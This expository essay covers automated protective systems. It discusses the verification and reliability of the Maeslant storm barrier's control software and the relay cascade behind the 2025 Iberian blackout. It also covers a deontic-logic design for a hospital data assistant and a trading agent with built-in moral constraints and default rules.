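The main omission was that nobody had formally specified the BOS script, the module containing the rules for when and how to operate the barrier. The strongest checks therefore covered how the parts of BOS work together rather than whether the barrier would close at the right moment.

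The handwritten code was another weak point. Some years later, Madlener and two colleagues checked the code that determines whether the water will be too high against its Z specification and found discrepancies. These weren't necessarily dangerous, but they meant that checking the specification alone wasn't enough.

Goorden and colleagues have since modelled part of the BOS script with a different method, supervisory control synthesis. Engineers describe what the equipment can do and which rules it must obey, and a program derives a controller that can't break the rules. Deriving the controller from 19 component models and 95 requirement models took a couple of seconds.

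Writing down the right rules was harder. The team first required BOS to wait for the port to confirm its message before filling the docks. Experts on BOS pointed out that this was wrong, because BOS should issue a warning and carry on if no confirmation arrives in time. With the first version, the method would have produced a controller that was guaranteed to obey its rules but could have left Rotterdam open to the sea if nobody in the port replied.

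### The 2025 check of the gate controls

Rijkswaterstaat plans to replace the barrier's control software and wants a formal description of it first. In *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) modelled BesW, which controls the pumps, valves and doors. They translated a design document with 15,000 lines of low-level code into about 5,000 lines of mCRL2, a formal language. The model includes the manual and test modes and equipment failures, and has about 500 trillion possible states.

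They then checked 40 properties, taken partly from the design document and partly from conversations with experts on the barrier. One property was that BesW treats the door as open only when at least two switches agree. The results were:

| Result | Properties |
|---|---|
| True at once | 36 |
| True after rewording | 3 |
| False | 1 |

Experts had deliberately left a condition out of one of the three properties that needed rewording, to test whether the check would detect the omission, and it did. The false property was that the dock pumps stay off when a gate isn't in the right position. It came from an older specification and concerned a function no longer in use, so the error was in the list of properties rather than in BesW.

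Building the model also exposed a fault in the design document. When some pumps malfunction, BesW can switch on more of the others than the power supply allows. Routine test closures might never reveal this fault, because it appears only after pumps have malfunctioned.

Beers and colleagues had to simplify the model, which omits the exact timing of signals and the protocol for communicating with BOS. It uses only a few representative water levels, and the check didn't cover every combination of failed pumps and valves. A fault in any of these areas could remain undetected. The proof also covers only the design, so somebody still has to check that the installed program matches it, as the discrepancies in BOS showed. Rijkswaterstaat keeps the model confidential for national security reasons, so outsiders can examine only the list of properties.

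Such proofs also do not cover the forecast or the barrier's physical condition. Even if the program follows its rules correctly, the gates may fail to close because the storm takes an unexpected course or a valve has rusted.

### From one in 1,000 to one in ten

Engineers express the reliability of equipment that is rarely needed as a failure probability per demand, meaning the chance that it fails on an occasion when it has to work. For the Maeslant Barrier, this covers software, machinery and people together. The figure has changed a great deal, as Mooyaart recounts:

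| When | Failures to close | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1 in 1,000 | Limit for the contractor |
| 2003 | About 1 in 10 | Estimate by the consultancy NRG |
| After a 2006 study | 1 in 100 | Relaxed limit |
| Later assessments, including 2014 and 2022 | Often worse than 1 in 100 | Regular estimates |

The estimated risk of failure rose between 1997 and 2003 because the assumptions changed, not because the barrier deteriorated. The designers had estimated a single failure probability for all the software together, whereas NRG estimated one for each task. If a closure needs 50 tasks and each fails once in 1,000 times, at least one fails in about 5% of closures. NRG's lowest estimate for a single task was already higher than the designers' figure for all the software. The designers had also assumed a first-rate safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat hadn't set up.

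Rijkswaterstaat decided that it could no longer meet the limit of one in 1,000. The 2006 study found that a limit of one in 100 would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes, so the agency adopted that limit, which is now part of Dutch law. That calculation makes it easier to defend relaxing a safety requirement the agency had failed to meet.

To meet the new limit, Rijkswaterstaat introduced stricter, risk-based maintenance and made repairs by staff during a closure part of the official procedure. If the automatic system failed one time in ten, for example, and staff could fix nine out of ten of these failures before the water got too high, the barrier would fail only once in 100 times. The designers had removed people because they make mistakes, but Rijkswaterstaat needed them again to deal with faults that nobody had programmed a response to.

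This means that the designers had concentrated on human error and underestimated failures of the software and the organisation. It doesn't refute the case for automation, because people may be poor at deciding whether to close the barrier but good at repairing a stuck valve.

The estimates are uncertain too. The barrier closes for a test only once a year, just before the storm season, and rarely closes in storms. Even 30 successful closures in a row would not rule out a failure rate of one in ten, since a barrier that failed that often would still have such a run about 4% of the time. Engineers therefore have to estimate the barrier's failure rate from those of its individual parts. The resulting analysis has more than 1,200 pages of diagrams, and Mooyaart considers it difficult or perhaps impossible to adapt. In 2022 Rijkswaterstaat's own reliability experts said that the assessment missed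 important ways the barrier could fail.

### From failed closures to floods

How often the barrier's failures would cause a flood depends on two numbers:

floods per year = dangerous storms per year × failures per closure

For the first number, Mooyaart uses a simple formula, in which *h* is the highest water level in metres:

storms per year above h = 10^(−(h − 2.1) / 0.75)

Each additional 75 centimetres makes a storm ten times rarer. For the closing level of 3.00 metres, the formula gives 10^(−1.2) = 0.063 storms a year, or one in 16 years. For the critical level of 3.60 metres, it gives 10^(−2) = 0.01, or one in 100 years. With one failure in 100 closures, the flood frequency is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one flood in 10,000 years. The table compares the different failure rates:

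| Failures per closure | Failed closure | Flood | Chance of a flood in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Once in 160 years | Once in 1,000 years | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | Once in 1,600 years | Once in 10,000 years | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Once in 16,000 years | Once in 100,000 years | 0.08% |

Most failures to close wouldn't cause a disaster, because only about one in six of the storms that raise the water above 3.00 metres also raises it above 3.60. But if the barrier failed to close one time in ten, as NRG estimated, a child born in Rotterdam would have had roughly an 8% chance of experiencing a catastrophic flood in an 80-year lifetime.

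The calculation leaves out the chance that the closed barrier breaks under the pressure of the sea, which Mooyaart's simple model puts at only about once in a million years. In his more detailed analysis, failure to close accounts for more than 70% of the flood frequency in Rotterdam. Both versions assume that the barrier is equally likely to fail in any storm. This may be too optimistic, because the worst storms are the most likely to cut off the electricity or keep staff from reaching the barrier to repair it.

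### The closure of 21 December 2023

Storm Pia crossed the North Sea just before Christmas 2023. The tide was weak that day, but the wind raised the water at Hook of Holland, near the barrier, almost two metres above the normal high tide. Zijderveld and colleagues reconstruct the closure from the first call to the staff:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December, about 01:00 | BOS pages the staff and expects to close at 20:10 |
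| About 03:00 | The team is complete |
| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives the request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The signals for ships turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates leave their docks |
| About 20:40 | The gates start to sink |
| About 21:30 | Both gates are on the bottom |
| 22:20 | The sea peaks at 3.13 metres at Hook of Holland |
| 22 December, about 02:00 | The river side is now higher than the sea |
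| About 04:00 | The gates are afloat again |
| About 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

BOS controlled the whole closure, and the staff didn't have to intervene. The gates moved at exactly the time BOS had calculated 19 hours earlier. Ships couldn't reach the port through the New Waterway for about ten and a half hours.

The decision was close because the national water centre's 10:00 forecast that morning put the water at Rotterdam at 3.00 metres with the barrier open, exactly the closing level. The sea at Hook of Holland then rose three centimetres higher than forecast. Without the closure, the water in Rotterdam would probably have reached about 3.00 metres, still well below the critical level. Zijderveld and colleagues credit the barrier with preventing serious disruption, rather than a catastrophe, in the area behind it.

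The closure tested BOS under real conditions, but it was only one success, in a moderate storm. Water at Hook of Holland rises as high as it did during Pia about six times in 100 years. The rivers were high but not extreme, and there was only one storm tide.

The barrier had closed in storms before, in November 2007 and January 2018, but Pia was the first storm to bring a forecast above the normal closing level. The storm report therefore calls the 2023 closure, which BOS both decided on and carried out, the first automatic closure at that level. *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, by Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, describes all earlier closures as tests or the result of intervention by the barrier's manager. That seems to conflict with H2O, which called the 2007 closure the work of a computer. Both can be right if people decided to close the barrier in 2007 and BOS then carried out the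 closure.

### A higher sea and an ageing system

If the sea rises by 25 centimetres and storms stay the same, the formula for storms gives about 2.2 times as many storms above any given water level. The barrier would have to close about once every seven years instead of once every 16, and floods would be 2.2 times as frequent unless the barrier were made more reliable or the dikes were raised. Mooyaart compared the costs of these measures with the damage from floods and found that, after such a rise, the best limit on how often the barrier fails to close could be about ten times stricter. This result depends heavily on the cost of making the barrier more reliable.

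One promising improvement concerns common-cause failures, in which one problem disables several identical parts. Suppose either of two pumps is enough, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 times. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a batch of faulty seals, both fail about once in 1,000 times. Each gate has about 35 pumps, so an estimate of the failure rate that ignores shared causes could be far too low. Mooyaart recommends starting with the test records of these parts.

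More frequent closures also leave less time for repairs. In February 2022, three severe storms hit the Dutch coast within five days. If the first storm in such a series damages the gates, the barrier may not be ready for the next. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that two separate storms will require closures within a month of each other about once in 150 years. They found that such clusters add little to today's flood risk, but they expect the effect to grow as the sea rises. They stress that their numbers are sensitive to the data and assumptions.

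Fewer people now understand the system. Few in industry still know Z and Promela, and Goorden and colleagues doubt that a software company could reuse the old specifications. Rijkswaterstaat also struggles to keep young technicians, and those it has can practise a full closure only about once a year. It has therefore tested a digital twin, a computer model of the barrier that can replay past closures and help predict when a pump will fail. Bakker and colleagues report that most of the staff who manage the barrier are enthusiastic about the twin, but that the technicians are more reserved. The technicians' view deserves particular weight because they would have to take over if BOS failed.

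### Who answers for a failure

Rijkswaterstaat, part of the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management, manages and maintains the barrier. It also calculates the risk that the barrier won't close and must comply with the legal limit of one failure in 100 closures. Contractors have done much of the work, and in 2007 the consortium that had built the barrier was still responsible for carrying it out under Rijkswaterstaat's direction. If the gates stayed open in a storm, the agency would have to account for it first, and the minister would have to answer to parliament.

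A broker can have its customers agree to bear the losses of the agents they connect. The people who live behind the barrier have signed no such agreement, and they can't choose a different closing level or switch to another barrier. They depend on Rijkswaterstaat to find out how likely a failure is and to make that public. The agency would still be responsible for an error by BOS, because it commissioned the system and keeps a team on duty with the power to overrule it.

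## Automatic protection in a power grid: the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Unlike the Maeslant Barrier, where one program acts for a whole region, a power grid has a very large number of small protective devices, most of which act for a single piece of equipment. On 28 April 2025, such devices disconnected so many power stations within half a minute that the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

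ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, calls the blackout Europe's first due to overvoltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) explains that the panel had members from the Spanish grid operator and regulator, but that experts from two unaffected operators led it.

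### Relays and remedial action schemes

A protective relay measures an electrical quantity, such as voltage or frequency, and disconnects equipment when the reading stays past a set limit for a set time. High voltage can destroy insulation and electronics, so solar farm owners have good reason to install one. According to EPRI (2025), a research institute for the power industry, most Spanish solar and wind plants on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid are set to disconnect after about one second at 444 kV, or after about 0.2 seconds at 480 kV.

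A remedial action scheme takes readings from a wider area and triggers corrections that engineers have already planned. Suppose two power lines carry the output of several dams out of a valley. If one line fails, the scheme might shut down some of the turbines before the other line overloads. A relay that protects a single turbine would not do this, because nothing is wrong with the turbine. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when there is too little generation, combines features of both. Each of its relays measures only the local frequency, but the grid operator coordinates their settings so that customers lose power in planned stages.

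A relay is an agent only in the weak sense that a thermostat is, because it applies a fixed rule. Its principal is usually the owner of the equipment, whereas a remedial action scheme acts for the grid operator. A relay can therefore serve its principal by disconnecting equipment even when the disconnection is bad for everyone else.

### Why losing a power station can raise the voltage

An alternating-current grid carries both the power that runs lamps and motors and reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (Mvar). Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long power lines supply reactive power when they carry little power.

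Spanish wind and solar plants normally absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 megavars (Mvar) while generating 100 megawatts (MW) absorbs only 10 Mvar at 50 MW, and none once it disconnects. The voltage therefore tends to rise whenever such a plant cuts its output, even if the voltage is already too high. Gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants had a duty to respond to the voltage itself. The grid operator also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but its staff had to switch them by hand.

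Spain's rules left very little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators were permitted to disconnect. The 400 kV grid could reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Older plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kV and newer ones up to 440 kV, which left a margin of 5 kV for newer plants and none for older ones.

### Half an hour of oscillations

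From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Spain and Portugal swung about 0.63 times a second. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, traced the swings to one solar farm in Badajoz and suspected a fault in its controls. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) also describes a slower swing from 12:19 to 12:22, a familiar kind in which distant parts of the European grid move against each other.

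Operators in Spain and France followed their protocol for such swings. They cut Spanish exports, connected more lines and fixed the flow on the direct-current link to France at 1,000 MW. This reduced the swings, but less power now flowed over more lines, so the voltage rose. Staff had also switched off some shunt reactors during the swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

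Red Eléctrica had meanwhile asked for a gas-fired plant in the south to come online, which could have helped hold the voltage down. The plant needed an hour and a half to start and was due at 14:00.

### From the first large loss to the collapse

At 12:32:00 the voltage was still below 420 kV. Over the next 57 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW. Demand on the local grids also rose by about 317 MW, at least partly because rooftop solar systems were disconnecting. The rest of the sequence comes from the panel's factual report, as summarised in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, with the panel's final figures for lost generation:

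| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants disconnect at two substations in Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Rising quickly |
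| 12:33:20 | The line to Morocco disconnects | Rising quickly |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Rising quickly |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses | All |

Generators across continental Europe normally turn in step, at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). When Spain lost so much generation, its frequency fell and more power flowed in from France, until the two sides could no longer stay in step. Relays on the border then disconnected the lines.

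About 19 seconds passed between the loss at Granada and the first loss in Badajoz. The remaining losses in the first three rows took less than two seconds. An operator who understood the problem at once might have had time to switch on one or two reactors in those 19 seconds, but after that only automatic equipment could have been fast enough.

### Three plants on one stretch of grid

Take three plants, A, B and C, that share a stretch of grid. Each absorbs enough reactive power that losing it raises the voltage by 6 kV, which is roughly what happened near Granada, where the voltage rose from 418 to 424 kV. Their relays act above 428, 433 and 438 kV. The voltage is 425 kV when a cut in exports adds 4 kV:

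| What has just happened | Voltage | Next disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Exports fall | 429 kV | A, whose limit is 428 kV |
| A disconnects | 435 kV | B, whose limit is 433 kV |
| B disconnects | 441 kV | C, whose limit is 438 kV |
| C disconnects | 447 kV | No plant is left |

All three relays measured the voltage correctly and protected their own plants. But the voltage rise grew from 4 kV to 22 kV because each disconnection raised the voltage further for the plants still connected. Trading firms in the Flash Crash similarly made conditions worse for the remaining firms as they withdrew one after another.

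If A alone had had a limit of 440 kV, the voltage would have stayed at 429 kV and all three plants would have kept running. If B alone had had that limit, A would have disconnected and the cascade would have ended at 435 kV. If C alone had had it, all three would still have disconnected, because the voltage would have reached 441 kV. An owner therefore can't tell from one relay whether its setting is safe for the grid. Checking each relay separately would reveal no fault, even with a formal proof like the one for the Maeslant Barrier's gate controls.

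Besides changing relay settings, another remedy is for plants to absorb more reactive power. If each of the three plants could absorb enough to lower the voltage by 1 kV, together they would bring it from 429 kV down to 426 kV, and A's relay would not act.

### Which devices acted correctly

Under a Spanish order of 2020, a plant on the 400 kV grid must withstand 440 kV for at least an hour, and up to 480 kV briefly. On the 220 kV grid, the limits are 253 and 264 kV. These are minimum requirements, so a plant may stay connected at higher voltages if its equipment can withstand them.

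The panel found that many protection settings did not meet requirements or did not suit the grid. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements. Some plants disconnected instantly in response to voltage measured far from their grid connection point, although the rules apply to the voltage at that point.

| Device or plant | What happened | Assessment |
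|---|---|---|
| Transformer near Granada | Disconnected with the 400 kV grid at 417.9 kV | Too early, according to Red Eléctrica |
| Solar plant in Cáceres | Disconnected below 253 kV, by its owner's account | Too early, according to Red Eléctrica |
| Solar plants in Badajoz, first substation | Disconnected at a recorded 435.4 kV | Disputed |
| Wind farms in Segovia | Disconnected | No data from the connection point |
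| A 220 kV line, Arganda–Loeches | Disconnected after a faulty voltage reading | Wrong reading |
| Load shedding in Spain and Portugal | Disconnected pumps and customers in stages | As designed, according to the panel |
| Alternating-current lines to France | Disconnected when the two sides fell out of step | Correct, according to Red Eléctrica |

The Granada relay may have measured a dangerous voltage correctly, because it was on the transformer's 220 kV side. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's adjustable ratio was still set for the low voltages of the earlier swings. A transformer set to deliver 220 kV when the grid is at 380 kV, for example, delivers 242 kV when the grid reaches 418 kV. That is 10% above normal on the plant's side, although the grid is well within its limits. The problem would then be the transformer's slow adjustment, and replacing the relay would not have helped.

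The Badajoz reading of 435.4 kV is hard to interpret because it may already include the rise caused by the disconnection. Red Eléctrica used slower measurements to argue that the voltage had been within limits before the disconnection. The 0.4 kV matters because a plant that only had to withstand 435 kV would be allowed to disconnect above that level.

The panel never established a cause for most of the losses in the five provinces, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. The grid had too few high-resolution recorders, and the panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* reported that these delays slowed the investigation and that some data were still missing in October 2025. Endesa and Iberdrola, two of the largest generators, did share unpublished data with Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren for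 a university study of the blackout. Such data can be useful, but outsiders can't check them.

### Why load shedding made the voltage worse

Load shedding in Spain started when the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. It first disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants, then another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz, and started disconnecting other customers at 49 Hz. Load shedding was meant to correct a shortage of generation. If demand exceeds supply by 2,000 MW, switching off 2,000 MW of pumps restores the balance.

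On 28 April, the generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high. As the scheme cut off customers, the lines carried less power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. A remedial action can be correct for the reading that triggers it and still worsen the fault that caused the reading. The direct-current link was set to hold its flow constant regardless of frequency, so it kept exporting 1,000 MW to France almost to the end, which added to the shortage.

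UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist a change in frequency. Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia, but more inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency without lowering the voltage.

Official definitions are also designed for voltage problems that develop slowly. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the part of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Europe's scale for grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the high voltage that caused the blackout did not qualify as a violation in either Spain or Portugal.

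### The dispute over blame

The Spanish government published its account in June 2025. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the government ruled out a cyberattack, described a chain reaction with several causes, and criticised miscalculations by Redeia, the parent company of Red Eléctrica.

Red Eléctrica's own report of the same month mainly blamed the generating companies. It said that conventional plants hadn't absorbed the reactive power they were supposed to, especially in the south. It also said that renewable plants had missed their required proportion in about 22% of cases, and that several plants had disconnected without good reason. Engineers design a grid to survive the failure of any one component, and Red Eléctrica counted 12 failures that day.

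Red Eléctrica itself describes a cascade, in which each disconnection raised the voltage and caused others. The later failures on its list were therefore partly consequences of the earlier ones, and counting them separately makes the blackout look more like bad luck than it was. A grid that survives one independent failure may still be unprepared for one that leads to ten more.

The generating companies replied that Red Eléctrica had known about the grid's voltage problems from earlier warnings, according to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada*. EPRI's slides provide some support for this. They cite a 2023 Red Eléctrica conference talk and chart the hours of high voltage at a substation and the number of power plants that overvoltage protection had disconnected. Renewable energy associations added that their members were not legally allowed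 to take part in voltage control at the time, as Strategic Energy reports. This is a good answer to the complaint that renewable plants didn't respond to the voltage, but it doesn't excuse relays that acted below the required limits.

The panel did not assign liability, and its findings support parts of each account. The rules demanded that conventional plants match the required reactive power at least 75% of the time, and some did not. But the rules didn't specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and plants faced no penalty for falling short. On the operator's side, Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores por posibles infracciones durante el apagón* (2026) lists the manual control of important equipment and the lack of real-time checks on whether plants delivered the expected reactive power.

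The early disconnections seem the clearest failing, because the owners could have checked their settings against the written limits beforehand. Red Eléctrica's responsibility is harder to judge. It relied on conventional plants to hold the voltage, which was reasonable if they followed the rules, but without real-time checks it couldn't know whether they did. The regulators' responsibility is easy to overlook, but they had accepted a 435 kV limit for the grid that left some plants with no margin.

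### The regulator's cases

The CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, opened 20 cases on 17 April 2026. In one, it alleges that Red Eléctrica committed a "very serious" breach of its duties in planning the mix of power stations for the day of the blackout. The other 19 concern alleged "serious" breaches at gas, renewable and nuclear plants owned by Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy, Repsol and Bahía de Bizkaia Electricidad. The cases may take nine to 18 months, depending on how serious the alleged breach is, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026).

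The CNMC opened 35 more cases a week later, including a very serious one against the operator of the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants. El Món's *Nou expedient sancionador a Iberdrola per l'apagada general del 2025* reports a third very serious case, which brought the total to at least 56. In that case, the CNMC suspects Iberdrola of cutting production without permission or repeatedly failing to make capacity available.

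No company is accused in these cases of causing the blackout. The regulator considers that the blackout had many causes, and the cases concern separate breaches that may have affected the grid, some over long periods. Such breaches are easier to prove, because an investigator can show that a plant's relay acted below the required voltage without having to show that the blackout would otherwise have been avoided.

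In June 2026, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible fines at 558 million euros. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that by early December the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines, which are for minor breaches and can't exceed 600,000 euros. The regulator may downgrade some cases from serious to minor, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

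In October 2026, the CNMC warned the operator, Red Eléctrica, about poor coordination and began reviewing its protocols, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

### What has changed since

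Red Eléctrica first kept more gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants running so that more generators could respond to the voltage. By April 2026 it put the cost of this "reinforced operation" at 666 million euros, or about four cents a day for a customer on the regulated tariff who uses 300 kilowatt-hours a month.

A cheaper long-term solution is to have renewable plants control the voltage themselves. Spain changed its rules on 12 June 2025 to allow this, although full implementation was to take longer. The panel wants generators everywhere to do this where possible. It also recommends automatic switching for shunt reactors and a normal voltage range of 380 to 420 kV for the Spanish grid. The lower ceiling would leave a margin of 15 to 20 kV before plants may disconnect.

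The panel also wants grid operators to check that every generator's protection settings match the requirements, and Red Eléctrica made a similar recommendation in its report. A higher limit or a longer delay exposes equipment to more stress. The owner pays for a damaged inverter, while the benefit of staying connected goes mostly to others, so without a rule owners are unlikely to choose the safest setting for the grid. A one-second delay lets a brief spike pass but can't stop a steady rise in voltage, so it is most useful together with reactors that switch on automatically within that second.

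Grid operators can neither observe nor control most rooftop solar systems, so the panel recommends requiring manufacturers to design new ones to stay connected through short periods of high voltage.

Another recommendation is to investigate every unexpected disconnection, even a harmless one. On the morning of the blackout, between 11:04 and 11:09, the voltage in parts of the grid rose by about 30 kV, and two transformers that supplied the railways near Zaragoza disconnected although the grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica later called this a prelude to what happened at other substations. Investigators could hardly have finished their work in the 90 minutes before the blackout, but investigating similar events on earlier days might have exposed badly adjusted transformers and relays.

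Better records would make such investigations possible. The panel asks for more high-resolution recorders and wants generators and grid operators to practise delivering standardised data within 24 hours of a major event. It also asks for realistic tests, at least every three years, of the plants that have to restart the grid after a blackout. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid failed on 28 April, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours.

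The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them. It has therefore urged national regulators to check compliance and to use financial incentives and penalties, so that a plant can no longer fail to control the voltage at no financial cost.

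## Moral rules written into the agent: a hospital data assistant

The relays in the Iberian blackout protected their own plants and had no rule about harm to anyone else. In *Combining Moral Theory, Modal Logic and MAS to Create Well-Behaving Artificial Agents* (2009), Vincent Wiegel and Jan van den Berg propose giving software agents their own moral constraints, because designers can't foresee every situation an agent will face. Their example is a hospital's data assistant, which must inform a patient's family doctor but not the insurer.

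Designers could build the assistant without any connection to the insurer. The philosopher James Moor calls such a program an implicit ethical agent, because it can't break the rule but doesn't reason about it. Wiegel wanted to build an explicit ethical agent, which judges possible acts and can give some account of how it reached its judgement.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The design uses the belief-desire-intention model, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, a desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the agent has committed to.

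Two years earlier, Wiegel's *SophoLab* had shown how to program these parts with JACK, a software package for building agents. Beliefs are tables of facts, desires are events that start a search for a suitable plan, and intentions are the plans the program selects. A plan is a list of steps, such as "open the record, copy the diagnosis, send it". Wiegel didn't claim that this came close to human moral reasoning.

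### The duty to inform as a formula

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Jeroen van den Hoven and Gert-Jan Lokhorst combined it in 2002 with logics of knowledge and action, which gives the following operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O(p) | p is obligatory |
| P(p) | p is permissible, because there is no obligation to the contrary |
| K_i(p) | Agent i knows that p |
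| [i STIT: p] | Agent i sees to it that p |

Let a be the assistant, g the family doctor, n the insurer and d a new diagnosis. In this notation, the duty to inform is:

K_a(d) → O([a STIT: K_g(d)])

In words, if the assistant knows the diagnosis, it ought to see to it that the family doctor knows it too. The duty concerns a result, not a particular step, so if the assistant sends the doctor an e-mail and it bounces, the assistant has to try something else.

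The rule about the insurer could take two forms:

- O(¬[a STIT: K_n(d)]): the assistant must not inform the insurer.
- O([a STIT: ¬K_n(d)]): the assistant must see to it that the insurer doesn't know.

If the family doctor passes the diagnosis on to the insurer, the assistant has kept the first rule but not the second. The first is the sensible choice because no hospital program could guarantee the second, but it does not prevent indirect disclosure.

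The insurer is a special case because the information came from medical care. Wiegel borrows the idea of separate "spheres" of society from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. When a patient tells a doctor something in the sphere of medical care, nobody may use it in the sphere of insurance without the patient's explicit consent.

### Checking a plan before adopting it

In Wiegel's software, a new fact or a request for information triggers a search for a plan. The program first collects the plans that can handle that kind of event. It then checks each plan's preconditions against the program's tables, which include the moral obligations, and drops any plan that fails. If several remain, a higher-level plan ranks them.

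Suppose a hospital laboratory confirms that a patient has diabetes, and the assistant has three plans:

| Plan | Informs the family doctor? | Informs the insurer? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the result to everyone with a file on the patient | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| Store the result and send nothing | No | No | Breaks the duty to inform |
| Send the result to the family doctor | Yes | No | Adopted |

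The second plan shows why a list of prohibitions isn't enough. An assistant that never sent anything would break no prohibition, but the family doctor might prescribe the wrong drug as a result.

### When a paramedic asks for data

Now suppose that a paramedic is treating an unconscious patient and asks the assistant about allergies, but the designers never thought of paramedics. The assistant needs a default for requests that no rule covers:

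| Default | The paramedic | A stranger with a good story |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid what isn't listed | Gets nothing, and may give a dangerous drug | Gets nothing |
| Allow what isn't listed | Gets the data at once | Gets the data at once |
| Treat it as unknown and ask a doctor | Gets the data if a doctor answers in time | Probably gets nothing |

The usual definition of permission allows anything that no obligation rules out, so it favours allowing the request. Wiegel finds this problematic because the definition would also permit shooting someone if the programmer had forgotten to mention it.

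Wiegel and van den Berg don't settle the matter, because their conclusion appears to contradict their earlier ranking of the options. They also differ from Wiegel's thesis on the effect of "closed-world" tables, in which anything missing counts as false. In the thesis, Wiegel warns that a closed table of obligations would make anything the designer forgot to list as good count as wrong. The 2009 paper describes the opposite effect.

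A paramedic missing from the table is not permitted to receive the data if the table lists permitted recipients, and is not forbidden to receive it if the table lists forbidden ones. A designer therefore has to specify the default separately.

Wiegel prefers "open-world" tables, which store both true and false statements and treat anything else as unknown. These tables describe the assistant's information most accurately, but the assistant still needs a rule for what to do when the answer is unknown. For a hospital, the best default is probably to refuse unlisted requests but give identified emergency staff immediate access, and to have someone check the record of that access afterwards.

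### A trading agent's list of permitted orders

A trading agent needs a default too. Suppose its principal lets it trade 50 named stocks on one exchange and forbids everything else. The agent holds 10,000 shares worth $50 each when that exchange suspends trading because of a technical fault. Another exchange is still open, but the agent isn't allowed to use it. If the price falls 4% before the agent can sell, the restriction has cost the principal $20,000.

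An agent allowed to take unlisted actions could have sold on the other exchange, but it could also have borrowed money or bought options that its principal had never considered, and lost far more than $20,000. Forbidding unlisted orders is therefore the better default in trading. A refusal in a hospital may lead to a death, but in trading it usually costs money, and the principal can estimate the amount in advance. The principal can also reduce it by listing a few exits, such as a second exchange for orders that reduce a position.

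Neither default deals with spoofing, however, because each sell order and each cancellation is on the list. Spoofing is an offence because of the intention behind these actions, which a list of single orders cannot express.

### Why "do not lie" is hard to program

The difficulty with spoofing is part of a wider problem that Wiegel met when he tried to program prohibitions. A program can send the sentence "the patient is healthy", but it has no separate operation for lying. Whether the sentence is a lie depends on what the sender believes. Similarly, "killing" is a name for the many different acts that bring about a death.

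Wiegel considered two ways to program such a prohibition. One is to give the agent a plan for obeying it and rank this plan above all others, but "not lying" has no steps to carry out. The other is to add a precondition to every plan that might break the rule. This works only if the designers know in advance which plans could break it and in what circumstances.

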